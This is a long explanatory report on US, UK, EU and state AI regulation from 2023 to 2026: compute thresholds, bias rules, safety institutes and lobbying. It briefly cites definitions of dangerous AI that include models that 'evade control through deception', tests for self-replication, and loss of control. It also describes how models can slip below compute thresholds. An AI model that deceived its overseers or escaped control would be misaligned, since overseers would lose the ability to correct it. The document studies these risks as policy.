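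In his newsletter, Big Technology, Alex Kantrowitz replied to the charge that warnings about extinction are marketing. He thinks any percentage for the risk is guesswork, but that many people in Silicon Valley sincerely fear extinction. In his view, their warnings are bad for business. AI was already unpopular in the United States, and politicians were using the researchers' statements to call for hearings and for pauses in building data centers. Meanwhile, OpenAI and Anthropic needed rapid growth to justify their valuations and prepare to sell shares. "If it's a marketing attempt, it's a massive failure," he wrote. He acknowledged that speaking out can help the whistleblowers' careers, through book deals and jobs with lobby groups, but did not think this made their warnings false.

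Events that month gave Kantrowitz some support. According to Phillips, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced research until strict safety rules were in place. No company would want publicity that led to such a bill. However, the bill was far from becoming law, and the accord that the companies signed three weeks later placed a far smaller burden on them. The warnings created a risk of expensive restrictions, but by early October that risk had not materialized.

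Kantrowitz's argument also fits some warnings better than others. He was writing about employees who spoke out in 2026, when politicians were ready to act. A chief executive who spoke of extinction in 2023, when restrictions seemed remote, risked little and could gain a reputation for building something powerful. Even a pause might not hurt every company equally. A pause that applied to everyone would slow the leading company's growth but also stop its rivals from catching up.

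All of these writers tend to argue about motives, although effects matter more for policy. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, describes economist Bruce Yandle's "Bootleggers and Baptists" model of laws that attract both principled and selfish supporters. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers profited because their legal competitors had to close. The Baptists' sincerity and the bootleggers' profits don't settle whether the ban was good for the town.

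The model allows for an academic author of *Frontier AI Regulation* who supports licenses out of fear of a pandemic and a company that supports them because it can afford the lawyers. Evidence about their motives would not show whether the academic is wrong about pandemics or lower the cost of a license for a start-up. Researchers could instead study whether a rule changes what the largest companies do and whether it keeps smaller ones out. One former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a large company may want the law to copy its existing practices, so that it has nothing new to pay for while its competitors have to catch up. A new safety rule that required only what OpenAI and Anthropic already did would be better evidence for Sacks's charge than any statement about extinction.

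Seymour's version has no comparable evidence behind it. Nobody has shown that customers buy more from a company after its employees say its product might kill them, though a business buyer could conceivably take such a statement as a sign of quality.

Some of the left-wing press has moved toward accepting both that AI is dangerous and that the companies building it deserve suspicion. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) argues that AI poses major threats, from labor market disruption to security dangers, and that managing them means taking on the industry's concentrated power. That position leads to rules a self-interested company would be unlikely to request, such as liability for harm, auditors with deep access to its models, and action against abuses of market dominance. Bengio and colleagues asked for the first two, and Anderljung and colleagues asked for the third.

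## What did the American and British governments take from these papers?

Researchers can recommend liability, audits and licenses, but only governments can impose them. From 2023 to 2026 the American and British governments decided a good deal about AI without passing new laws, mostly through executive orders, memos to agencies, summits and new institutes. Three kinds of evidence help to show whose priorities these decisions reflected:

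- wording or numbers that match an earlier proposal;
- what companies, unions and civil-rights groups had publicly asked for beforehand;
- what officials put into practice, and how much of it their successors kept.

A government document can match a paper's wording or recommendations without having been influenced by it. On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order declaring that workers need "a seat at the table". The same day, the British civil society letter to Rishi Sunak asked for an "equal seat at the table" for affected communities. Neither copied the other, because both used a stock phrase. Officials and researchers may also borrow from the same older text, and a group may get what it asked for because officials had already decided to do it. Unusual wording and concessions that officials first resisted are therefore better evidence of influence.

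### The definition in Biden's order

Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covered subjects from chip start-ups to tenant screening. Its main duties for AI companies applied to developers of "dual-use foundation models", broadly capable models that could seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health and safety. The order's definition came with examples of dangerous abilities, as did the definition of frontier AI in *Frontier AI Regulation*.

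| Ability | *Frontier AI Regulation*, July 2023 | Biden's order, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Lets a non-expert design and synthesize new biological or chemical weapons | Makes it much easier for non-experts to design, synthesize, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Persuasion | Produces and spreads highly persuasive, personalized disinformation | Not listed |
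| Hacking | Carries out cyberattacks of unprecedented power | Enables powerful attacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically |
| Escape from control | Evades control "through means of deception and obfuscation" | Evades control "through means of deception or obfuscation" |

The last row is the best evidence of a connection. Two groups of writers would be unlikely to choose that phrase independently, so whoever drafted the definition had probably read Anderljung and colleagues or a text that both groups used. The order also described these models as "trained on broad data", generally with self-supervision, a method in which a model learns from unlabeled material. That description goes back to a 2021 Stanford report on foundation models, which Anderljung and colleagues quoted in a footnote.

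The American order defined a dangerous model more narrowly than the joint paper did because it left out disinformation, the item on the 2023 list that most resembled a harm people already faced. The order dealt with fake content separately, in provisions on labeling and watermarks.

Companies developing such models had to tell the government about their training plans, their protections for model weights and their safety test results. Until official guidance on testing was ready, the reports had to cover tests for help with biological weapons, the discovery of software flaws, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. That May, Shevlane and colleagues had listed a similar ability, self-proliferation, as a danger. But the promises that seven companies made at the White House in July also mentioned self-replication, so officials may have taken the list of required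 tests from those promises instead.

### How an example became a reporting rule

The order also used a number from an appendix to *Frontier AI Regulation*, 10^26 FLOP, as a compute threshold. A compute threshold is a rule that applies to a model once its training has used more than a set number of calculations. Researchers count these in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication, and 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros.

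In the appendix, Anderljung and colleagues wrote that they had no definite recommendation and gave 10^26 only as an example of a threshold above which a foundation model might have dangerous capabilities. They later suggested that models below the same number might be exempt, so that academics and small developers could be sure the rules did not apply to them. They estimated that the computing power for a training run of that size would cost nearly $100 million or more.

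They liked such a threshold because it is simple, a developer can check it before training begins, and anyone who can afford that much computing power can probably afford to comply. They also described two weaknesses. Methods improve each year, so developers can get more capability from the same number of calculations, and a fixed threshold gradually lets more dangerous models through. Someone could also download an open model just below the threshold and train it further. They suggested lowering the threshold over time by a formula and setting minimal requirements for releasing open models somewhat below it.

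Less than four months after the paper came out, Biden's order required reports on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. This rule applied only until the Commerce Department set its own conditions, which it was supposed to update regularly. The order had no formula for lowering the number.

The executive order included two thresholds that the appendix lacked. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genetic codes, the threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than the general threshold of 10^26. Owners also had to report any computing cluster that could perform 10^20 operations a second, which at full speed would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days. The biological threshold could apply to specialized models, which Anderljung and colleagues had left to other rules, so officials did not simply copy the paper.

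The appendix is a plausible source for 10^26, given the dates and the similar wording of the definitions. But 10^26 is a round number that exceeded the training compute of any model then in use, so officials who wanted to cover only future models could have chosen it without reading the appendix.

The consequences of crossing the line were also much milder than the paper's strongest proposals. The government adopted most of the second of the paper's three building blocks, visibility for regulators, and asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to work on guidelines, which belong to the first. It did not create a licensing system, although OpenAI's Sam Altman and the paper had both supported licenses.

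### A co-author's objection

Sara Hooker, who led Cohere's research lab, co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) with 23 others. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) called the thresholds then in force "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She may not have changed her mind, since contributors to the 2023 paper did not have to endorse all of it.

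Part of Hooker's objection is technical. Governments had never explained why they chose 10^26, or 10^25 in the European Union. Smaller models were also overtaking larger ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), easily outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion. Many such gains came from better data and training methods. A model can also become more capable by doing more calculation while answering, which a count of training calculations does not include.

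Hooker's other objection, which the fairness and accountability researchers shared, was about priorities. No model in use in July 2024 met the American threshold, so the rule directed scrutiny at systems that did not exist yet. Models far below the threshold already produced toxic text and leaked private information from their training data. Hooker thought governments with few technical staff should state openly which future risks justified focusing on future systems. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* warned more directly that thresholds could divert people working on AI safety from "near-term, real-world risks".

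She proposed a threshold that moves with the models released each year, combined with an index of several measures of risk. A moving threshold would not go out of date as a fixed number does. But if it were always set to cover the top few percent of models, it would cover some every year even if none were dangerous, and it would still miss a small model that treated job applicants unfairly. The index could correct this only if it measured such harms.

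Her criticism is more damaging to the order than to the paper, whose appendix had acknowledged that the number would become outdated. Defenders reply that a threshold only needs to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* pointed out that the most advanced language models had consistently been those trained with the most computing power. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) called such thresholds one tool among many and recommended supplementing them with tests of a model's abilities.

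That was a good defense in 2023, but it has weakened since. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) explains that developers can now make a model below the threshold perform like one above it by using more computing power when the model is in use. This has limits, since a model as old as GPT-4 could not make good use of 100,000 times as much. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that developers can train a smaller model to imitate a larger one, and that adapting an existing model typically takes less than 1 percent of the computing power used in its original training. A threshold still helps regulators find the largest training runs, but staying below it is no longer good evidence that a model is harmless.

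### Civil rights and workers in the same order

The order also gave a lot of space to the harms that critics said the joint papers neglected, and one of its longer parts concerned civil rights. Biden told the attorney general to report within a year on AI in criminal justice, including sentencing, parole, police surveillance and predictive policing. The health department had to publish a plan for the automated systems that states use in public benefits, covering notice to recipients, checks for unjust denials, and appeals to a human reviewer. Other instructions covered hiring by federal contractors and tenant-screening software.

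The order's section on workers called for reports on AI's effects on jobs and on help for displaced workers. It required the Labor Department to publish principles for employers on job quality, pay and employee monitoring, and to remind employers who use AI to monitor staff that they must still pay for all hours worked. The section did not mention data workers either.

Earlier requests help explain these provisions. In October 2022 the White House science office published the nonbinding *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which called for protection from discriminatory algorithms, notice when a system is in use, and a human alternative. Much of the work on it took place while Alondra Nelson, one of the critics of AI safety's narrowness, led the office. In the summer of 2023, civil-rights groups urged the White House to make federal agencies follow the blueprint, and the order said that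 it built on the blueprint. This match suggests that the critics influenced Biden, if the match with *Frontier AI Regulation* suggests that safety researchers did.

The two sets of provisions had different legal force, though. On extreme risk, the order imposed reporting duties on companies. On bias and labor, it mostly required agencies to write reports, plans and guidance, and it only encouraged independent regulators to act, so a company with a biased hiring tool had no new duty to report it. The difference was partly because a president can instruct agencies directly but needs authority from Congress to command private companies. Biden based the reporting rule on a national defense law, which would have been hard to extend to tenant screening.

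The US government adopted strict rules on bias for its own use of AI. In March 2024 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued a memo, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, that gave agencies until December 1, 2024, to meet minimum standards for AI that affects people's rights or safety. Agencies had to stop using any such AI that didn't meet the standards by then, unless they obtained an extension or a waiver.

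For systems that affect rights, an agency had to test whether accuracy differed significantly between demographic groups. If it could not sufficiently reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination, it had to stop using the system to make decisions. It had to tell people when AI contributed to a decision against them, and offer human review where feasible. It also had to consult affected communities, possibly including federal employee unions, about the system's design and use. None of the joint papers asked for this much participation.

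The memo was close to the rule that the Dutch parents had needed. It would have required a federal agency with a fraud-scoring model like the Dutch tax authority's to look for worse results among foreign families, notify people when the system counted against them, and let them appeal. The agency would not have had to let people opt out, because the memo exempted fraud detection from that requirement.

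The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memo on the government's use of AI applied only to a small part of the economy. The law firm Crowell & Moring explained in *OMB Releases Final Guidance Memo on the Government's Use of AI* (2024) that the memo addressed only risks from agencies' own use of AI. It exempted intelligence agencies and did not require agencies to impose its standards on states that received federal grants. Another law firm, Seyfarth (2024), noted that the memo presumed a broad range of employment uses to affect rights, which would have protected many federal job applicants and employees but not people applying to private companies.

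The public also had some say in this memo. OMB published a draft two days after Biden signed the order and, according to OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), received about 200 written comments over the following month. During this period, the government was also paying attention to people who weren't worried about extreme risk.

### What came out of Bletchley Park

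The British government concentrated much more on extreme risk. At the AI Safety Summit it hosted in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories said that bias, privacy, fairness and human rights needed attention. But they also warned of serious, "even catastrophic", harm, and they devoted their plans for cooperation to the risks of frontier AI, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology.

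The Bletchley Declaration's term "frontier" came from the same debate as the joint papers, but its definition differed from the main one in Anderljung and colleagues' *Frontier AI Regulation*. The declaration defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in use, and included some narrow systems with dangerous abilities. Anderljung and colleagues had mentioned defining it by capability as an alternative, which some of them preferred because a regulator could apply it without first judging how dangerous a model was.

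The summit's most lasting result was the AI Safety Institute, which Sunak set up to test advanced models. It grew out of a government taskforce with an initial budget of £100 million. Its first plans covered misuse, the security of AI systems, loss of control and effects on society. It had no power to make companies submit models or to stop a release. In June, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised the British government early access to their models, so the institute began with a form of oversight the companies had accepted.

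Shevlane and colleagues had proposed a similar arrangement six months earlier, in which specialists would test for dangerous capabilities and developers would decide what to do about the results. The governments' choice of staff and advisers is stronger evidence of influence than the similarity of ideas. Jade Leung, a co-author of both that paper and *Frontier AI Regulation*, became the institute's chief technology officer. Bengio advised the taskforce that preceded it. When the United States set up its own AI Safety Institute within NIST, it made Paul Christiano, another co-author of the paper on model evaluation, its head of AI safety. These appointments are partly explained by how few people had relevant experience in 2023. Even so, these authors could shape policy much more directly than the unions that were absent from the summit.

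### The Senate's forums and roadmap

The American Senate took longer and heard from more kinds of people. Between September and December 2023, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and three other senators held nine closed meetings called AI Insight Forums. The first drew attention because Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Altman attended, but Deborah Raji and the leaders of the AFL-CIO and a large civil-rights coalition were also there. Later forums covered the workforce, high-impact uses such as health care and housing, elections, privacy, and copyright. One was about alignment and catastrophic scenarios, and another about national security.

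A good share of the meetings dealt with present harms, but the roadmap that the four senators published in May 2024 was less encouraging for the critics. Its most specific recommendation was to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI research and innovation outside defense. On discrimination, the senators stressed enforcing existing laws and asked committees to consider whether there were gaps. On workers, they supported training and consultation. Extreme risk did not get a binding rule either. The senators asked committees to work on how to assess risks from the most capable models.

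AI Now and other civil society groups responded to the senators' roadmap with a shadow report, *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat*. They objected that the senators had offered the industry large sums of public money and postponed the rules that would protect people from its products. That description is fair, but it does not show that fear of catastrophe had pushed present harms aside, because the senators left both to the committees and were most specific about spending. The forums also suggest that participation has limits, since unions and civil-rights leaders took part and still did not get the rules they wanted.

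### What survived the change of president

Donald Trump canceled Biden's order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. The federal reporting rule based on 10^26 FLOP had lasted less than 15 months. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent version in September 2024 but had not completed it.

The budget office's memo on AI and people's rights stayed in force for ten more weeks. In April 2025 the new administration replaced it with another memo, the Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025).

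| Duty on federal agencies | 2024 memo | 2025 memo |
|---|---|---|
| Assess a system's effects before use | Yes | Yes, including effects on civil rights |
| Test for differences between demographic groups | Yes | No specific duty |
| Tell people about a decision against them | Yes | No specific duty |
| Offer human review or appeal | Yes, where practicable | Yes, when appropriate |
| Let people opt out | Yes, where practicable, except in areas such as fraud detection | Only in pilot projects, when possible |
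| Consult affected communities | Yes | Only an option to submit feedback, where appropriate |
| Stop using a system that breaks the rules | Yes | Yes |

The second memo still counted decisions about housing, credit, jobs and government benefits as high-impact, and it still required agencies to watch for violations of civil-rights law. It also kept the right to a remedy, but dropped some of the rules that made the remedy useful, including those requiring agencies to compare groups and to tell people when AI was involved. An agency can hardly find discrimination without comparing groups, and people who don't know that AI was involved have little reason to appeal.

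In June 2025 the administration renamed the American AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and focused it mainly on cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and foreign AI systems. The following month, in its AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. The plan also called for national security testing of the most advanced models, training for workers, and research on AI's effect on jobs, but it did little to strengthen workers' rights.

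By 2026 the federal government was again asking to see models before release. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to examine advanced models before other trusted partners received them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Agencies were to decide which models qualified by testing their abilities in cyberattack and defense, not by counting FLOP. Participation was voluntary, and the service warned that the review would have gaps if major developers declined. None of the tasks the service lists concerns discrimination or working conditions.

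The administration did not always rely on consent. According to the Congressional Research Service, it required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. That was closer to the supervisory power in *Frontier AI Regulation* than anything Biden did, although it was a single intervention and not a system of published rules. The White House accord that six companies signed in September was voluntary. In the autumn of 2026, federal policy on the most capable models consisted mainly of voluntary testing for security risks, with occasional direct pressure on a company.

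In Britain the change came under a Labour government, elected in July 2024, that unions might have expected to be friendlier. On February 14, 2025, its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would not focus on freedom of speech or on bias, the subject most closely associated with fairness research, and would concentrate on threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute continued to study loss of control and some of AI's effects on society, including how chatbots persuade people and how users come to depend on them.

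### Did the papers cause this?

Some of the work on extreme risk outlasted work on bias in both countries. Both governments kept testing whether AI models could help with weapons and cyberattacks. Loss of control remained a major subject in Britain but became a minor one in American policy. Neither government began licensing, and the US federal compute threshold disappeared before most of the rules on bias did.

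A change of government explains much of what happened in the United States. Trump's administration opposed diversity programs throughout the federal government, including in areas unrelated to AI, so it would very likely have cut rules on demographic disparities even if nobody had written the joint papers. It probably kept the security tests because governments have long worried about weapons and hacking, and by 2026 the models had become much better at hacking. It did not keep them out of respect for AI safety researchers, since one of its advisers, David Sacks, had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering.

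This explanation works less well for Britain, where the same Labour ministers could have kept bias in the institute's remit. They may have wanted to stay close to Washington, though they did not give this as their reason. Three days before Kyle's announcement, Britain and the United States had both declined to sign a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI at a summit in Paris.

The papers may have contributed indirectly. Shevlane et al. and Anderljung et al. had treated dangerous capabilities as a separate subject with its own tests and experts. The institutes followed that division, which made it easy for later ministers to keep the tests for weapons and drop the work on bias. A single team that tested each model for both might have been harder to split, but this is speculation, and the American memo of 2024 shows that rules written specifically for discrimination could also be cut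 with a few deletions.

### Two editions of the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* is a comparison that depends less on elections. The governments at Bletchley Park asked for this review of the science, and Bengio chaired both full editions.

| Subject | January 2025 edition | February 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Own section | No section of its own |
| Labor | Section on the labor market | Section on the labor market |
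| Environment | Own section | No section of its own |
| Privacy and copyright | A section each | No sections of their own |
| Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | A section each | A section each |

The 2026 edition explained that it had been narrowed to emerging risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, and that other reviews, including one by a new United Nations scientific panel, would cover a wider range. Defenders of the joint papers had recommended this division of labor, and the 2026 edition had the advantage of naming who would cover the other risks. But general-purpose models can be biased too, so the new scope left out a documented harm of the kind of system under review.

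Labor remained a topic because AI's effects on workers are likely to grow as it becomes able to do more jobs. But the section is about employment and wages, so it offers little to people who label data. Critics often treat labor and bias as one neglected category, which hides the difference between them.

An American election cannot explain the report's narrower scope. Bengio, who chaired the report and had helped write most of the joint papers, is a more plausible influence here than in Washington, but he had also chaired the broader edition a year earlier. The British institute provided the secretariat for both editions, and it had stopped focusing on bias in its own work between the two.

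## When lawmakers wrote binding rules, which harms did they cover?

Laws are harder to undo than executive decisions. An American president can cancel an executive order on his first day back in office, and a British minister changed his AI institute's remit with an announcement. To write a law, legislators must also decide who has to act, what counts as harm, and what happens to companies that don't comply. The European Union passed the broadest AI law of the period. Congress had passed no general AI law by December 2026, so the states wrote most of the binding rules in the United States.

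The table compares the main laws and bills. "SB" stands for Senate Bill.

| Law or bill | Harm covered | Who is bound | Companies and unions | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Discrimination and other harm in hiring, welfare, policing and similar areas | Sellers and users of the systems | OpenAI, Google and Microsoft wanted general-purpose models kept out; European unions wanted stronger workplace rules | Duties delayed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
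| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society | Developers of the most capable models | OpenAI favored a separate category; Meta refused to sign the code of practice | Duties since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| California SB 1047 | Mass casualties and other catastrophes | Large developers, computing providers, auditors | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed; the actors' union supported | Vetoed in September 2024 |
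| California SB 53 | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Developers of the largest models | Industry groups opposed; Anthropic supported | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act; Illinois SB 315 | Similar catastrophes | Developers of the largest models | Industry groups opposed the New York bill | New York's starts in January 2027; Illinois's enacted in 2026 |
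| California SB 7 | Unfair automated decisions on hiring, promotion, discipline and firing | Employers that use such tools | Business groups opposed; the state labor federation supported | Vetoed in October 2025 |
| California SB 947 | Unfair automated discipline and firing | Employers, including public ones | The state labor federation supported | Signed; starts in July 2027 |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Discrimination in jobs, housing, credit, health care and similar areas | Developers and users of the systems | Technology and business groups criticized it; xAI sued | Repealed before it took effect |
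| Colorado SB 26-189 | Unexplained or mistaken decisions in the same areas | Developers and users of the systems | Business groups want changes to its draft rules | Starts in January 2027; state enforcement on hold |

### The two tracks of the AI Act

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Most of its duties depend either on what people use a system for or on how capable a general-purpose model is.

The high-risk uses include hiring and managing workers, school admissions, credit scoring, welfare decisions, policing and border control. A company that sells a system for one of these purposes must manage its risks, check its data for bias, keep records and make sure a person can oversee it. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Before using a high-risk system, most public bodies must assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights.

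These rules would have covered the Dutch tax authority's model, because the list includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. A system doesn't have to be general-purpose or highly capable to qualify. None of the five joint papers contains a comparable proposal.

The other track covers general-purpose models, which *Frontier AI Regulation* called foundation models. Every developer of one must document it, publish a summary of its training material and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order, and the European Commission can add models trained with less. The legal definition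 of systemic risk mentions harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole, which is broad enough to include large-scale discrimination.

The AI Act bans a few practices outright, including social scoring and, except for medical or safety reasons, software that infers emotions at work or school. These bans took effect in February 2025, before the duties on either track, so the first harms the Act addressed in practice were present ones.

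### How general-purpose models got their own track

OpenAI did not want its models on the high-risk list. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, reported for *Time* that the company was lobbying EU officials to weaken the Act while publicly calling for stronger rules. *Time* obtained documents showing this from the Commission through freedom of information requests.

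OpenAI sent EU officials a seven-page paper in September 2022, two months before it released ChatGPT. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," OpenAI wrote, as quoted by eDiscovery Today (2023), though it conceded that people could put the model to high-risk uses. Microsoft and Google had already argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that set out to apply AI to such uses, not on the often larger companies that build the underlying models. The duties in question covered transparency, traceability and human oversight, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Lobbied the EU To Water Down AI Regulation*.

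An unnamed Commission source said officials left a meeting with OpenAI thinking it feared "overregulation". According to International Business Times, the source added that the company "did not tell us what good regulation should look like". Eight months after the September paper, Sam Altman recommended licenses to the US Senate. The two positions do not strictly contradict each other. A company can want licenses for the most dangerous models and lighter rules for the ones it already sells, and that combination would have suited OpenAI well.

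Fortune (2023) reported that by March 2023 the European Parliament and the Council, which represents member governments, roughly agreed that the law should cover general-purpose AI. Under one proposal in Parliament, a company that substantially modified a general-purpose model would have counted as the provider of a high-risk system.

In April the AI Now Institute and more than 50 experts and organizations urged the EU to keep general-purpose models within the scope of its AI rules. They argued that these models had already caused wide-ranging harm, that flaws in a model carry over into the products built on it, and that developers should not escape responsibility with a standard disclaimer. They wanted rules to apply throughout a product's life, starting with development. Three months later, Anderljung and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Frontier AI Regulation*, though their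 concern was severe danger to the public. On this question, some of the industry's strongest critics were closer to that paper than to Jeremy Howard, who wanted governments to regulate how models are used.

The text that Parliament approved on June 14 created a separate category for foundation models, with fewer duties than high-risk systems. OpenAI had encouraged this, and Digital Watch's *OpenAI’s lobbying efforts* concluded that its lobbying had succeeded. Earlier drafts had contained language treating general-purpose systems as high-risk, which gives that view some support. But Google and Microsoft wanted much the same thing, and so did others who thought it made little sense to give a chatbot the same rules as a hiring tool. The text was also only Parliament's opening position for negotiations with the member governments.

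During negotiations over the EU AI Act in November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing the binding duties on foundation models with codes of conduct. The French developer Mistral also lobbied for lighter treatment. The final Act kept the binding duties. AI Now got rules that begin with the developer, and the companies avoided an automatic high-risk label. The Act placed its heaviest duties for models on the few that might cause very large-scale harm.

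### The code of practice and fundamental rights

The EU left much of the detail on systemic risk to a code of practice. Developers do not have to sign it, but they must still comply with the Act. Independent experts led the drafting, and two of them also helped write the joint papers. Bengio chaired one of the four working groups, and Markus Anderljung was a vice-chair of another.

The dispute was over which systemic risks every signatory would have to assess. The first draft, in November 2024, included large-scale discrimination among them. The third draft, in March 2025, moved risks to fundamental rights onto a list of risks that developers could consider but did not have to. Members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act protested that this made a legal requirement optional. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders withdrew from the process.

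The final code, published in July 2025, requires signatories to assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation.

The four risks on the European list match the four examples of dangerous capabilities in *Frontier AI Regulation*. Biden's order left out persuasion, so the European list is the closer match. Anderljung's role makes it plausible that the paper directly influenced the list, but by 2025 the same subjects were also common in companies' own safety policies and in government testing, and a different group of experts might well have chosen them too.

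Signatories to the code must still consider risks to fundamental rights, public health and society when they look for further systemic risks. A developer has to assess whether its model could help with weapons, but it can examine the evidence on discrimination and conclude that the risk is not systemic. For example, if many employers used a language model that rated job applicants lower for writing in a particular dialect, millions of people could be affected, but each employer's share of the harm would be small and hard to trace.

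The drafters had a reasonable defense, because discrimination depends heavily on how someone uses a model, and the high-risk track already covers hiring, welfare and policing. Defenders of the joint papers had recommended this division of labor, and the EU, unlike the United States, put both parts in the same law.

### The 2026 delay

The two halves started at different times. Most high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force that July, postponed them. These duties will now apply from December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring, welfare and policing, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, including through fines, began on schedule in August 2026.

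For 16 months, the EU can fine a developer that fails to assess whether its model could help with biological weapons, but nobody can use the AI Act to make a welfare office's supplier check its data for bias. The Commission's main reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were not ready. European data protection and equality laws still apply, and the Dutch authority fined the tax office in 2021 without the AI Act. But those laws mostly let people challenge a harmful system after it is in use, and the high-risk duties were supposed to catch problems earlier.

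The Omnibus also extended protection against one present harm by banning, from December 2, 2026, AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues had found unusually good evidence that open models worsen the problem of non-consensual intimate images. The ban is also cheaper for most businesses than a duty to audit hiring software, because few legitimate products depend on making such material.

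A separate EU law on platform work, which member states had to put into national law by the same day, covers working conditions. It requires a human to make any decision to end a platform worker's contract or close their account. The law includes online work, so it can help Europeans who label data through a platform, but it doesn't cover people in Kenya who do the same work for an American company.

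### The states' laws against catastrophe

California's legislature passed SB 1047, the first major American bill on catastrophic AI risk, in August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely. It would also have imposed duties on auditors and on companies that rent out computing power, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

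OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic first asked for changes and later said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Newsom objected that the bill would apply "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of large systems but ignore smaller models that could be just as dangerous, Kiowa County Press reported.

Some opponents of SB 1047 also used an argument familiar from fairness and accountability research. Members of Congress complained in a letter that the bill concentrated on "extreme misuse scenarios" and neglected harms such as deepfakes and discrimination. The New Republic replied that California already had laws against deceptive AI in elections, deepfake pornography and discrimination in employment. This is a good reply because a bill on catastrophic risk does not need to repeat existing law. The letter also shows that concern for present harms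 can help defeat a bill that the largest companies dislike, whatever the signatories intended.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, followed it with a milder bill, SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026. According to Center Forward (2026), SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety disclosures and risk assessments and to report incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It also sets up plans for CalCompute, a public computing service. Brundage and colleagues had asked in 2020 for public computing power for academics, and *Frontier AI Regulation* had recommended whistleblower protection.

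While Wiener's new bill, SB 53, and its New York counterpart, the RAISE Act, were still before legislators, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that both left out SB 1047's rules on developers' liability. The headline of Winshell's (2025) article, *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, says that California's version "trades away safety and liability provisions", and its publisher, the San Francisco Public Press, attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Legislators added a duty to hire an outside evaluator to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it. The RAISE Act lost a similar duty after fierce opposition, but CSIS found that Illinois kept one in SB 315.

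*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. All the state bills that CSIS compared cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes that an AI system commits with little human control. Most also cover loss of control. None would have helped the Dutch parents, since the current ones define a catastrophe as more than 50 or 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. That threshold is still much lower than the one Shevlane and colleagues set for extreme risk.

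California went further into auditing in 2026. Jordan Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that California had enacted SB 813, which grew out of a plan for the state to approve private organizations that verify AI models. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enroll with the state and allowed the public to report their misconduct. Such bills respond to the old complaint that companies evaluate their own systems, but much still depends on who chooses and pays the auditors.

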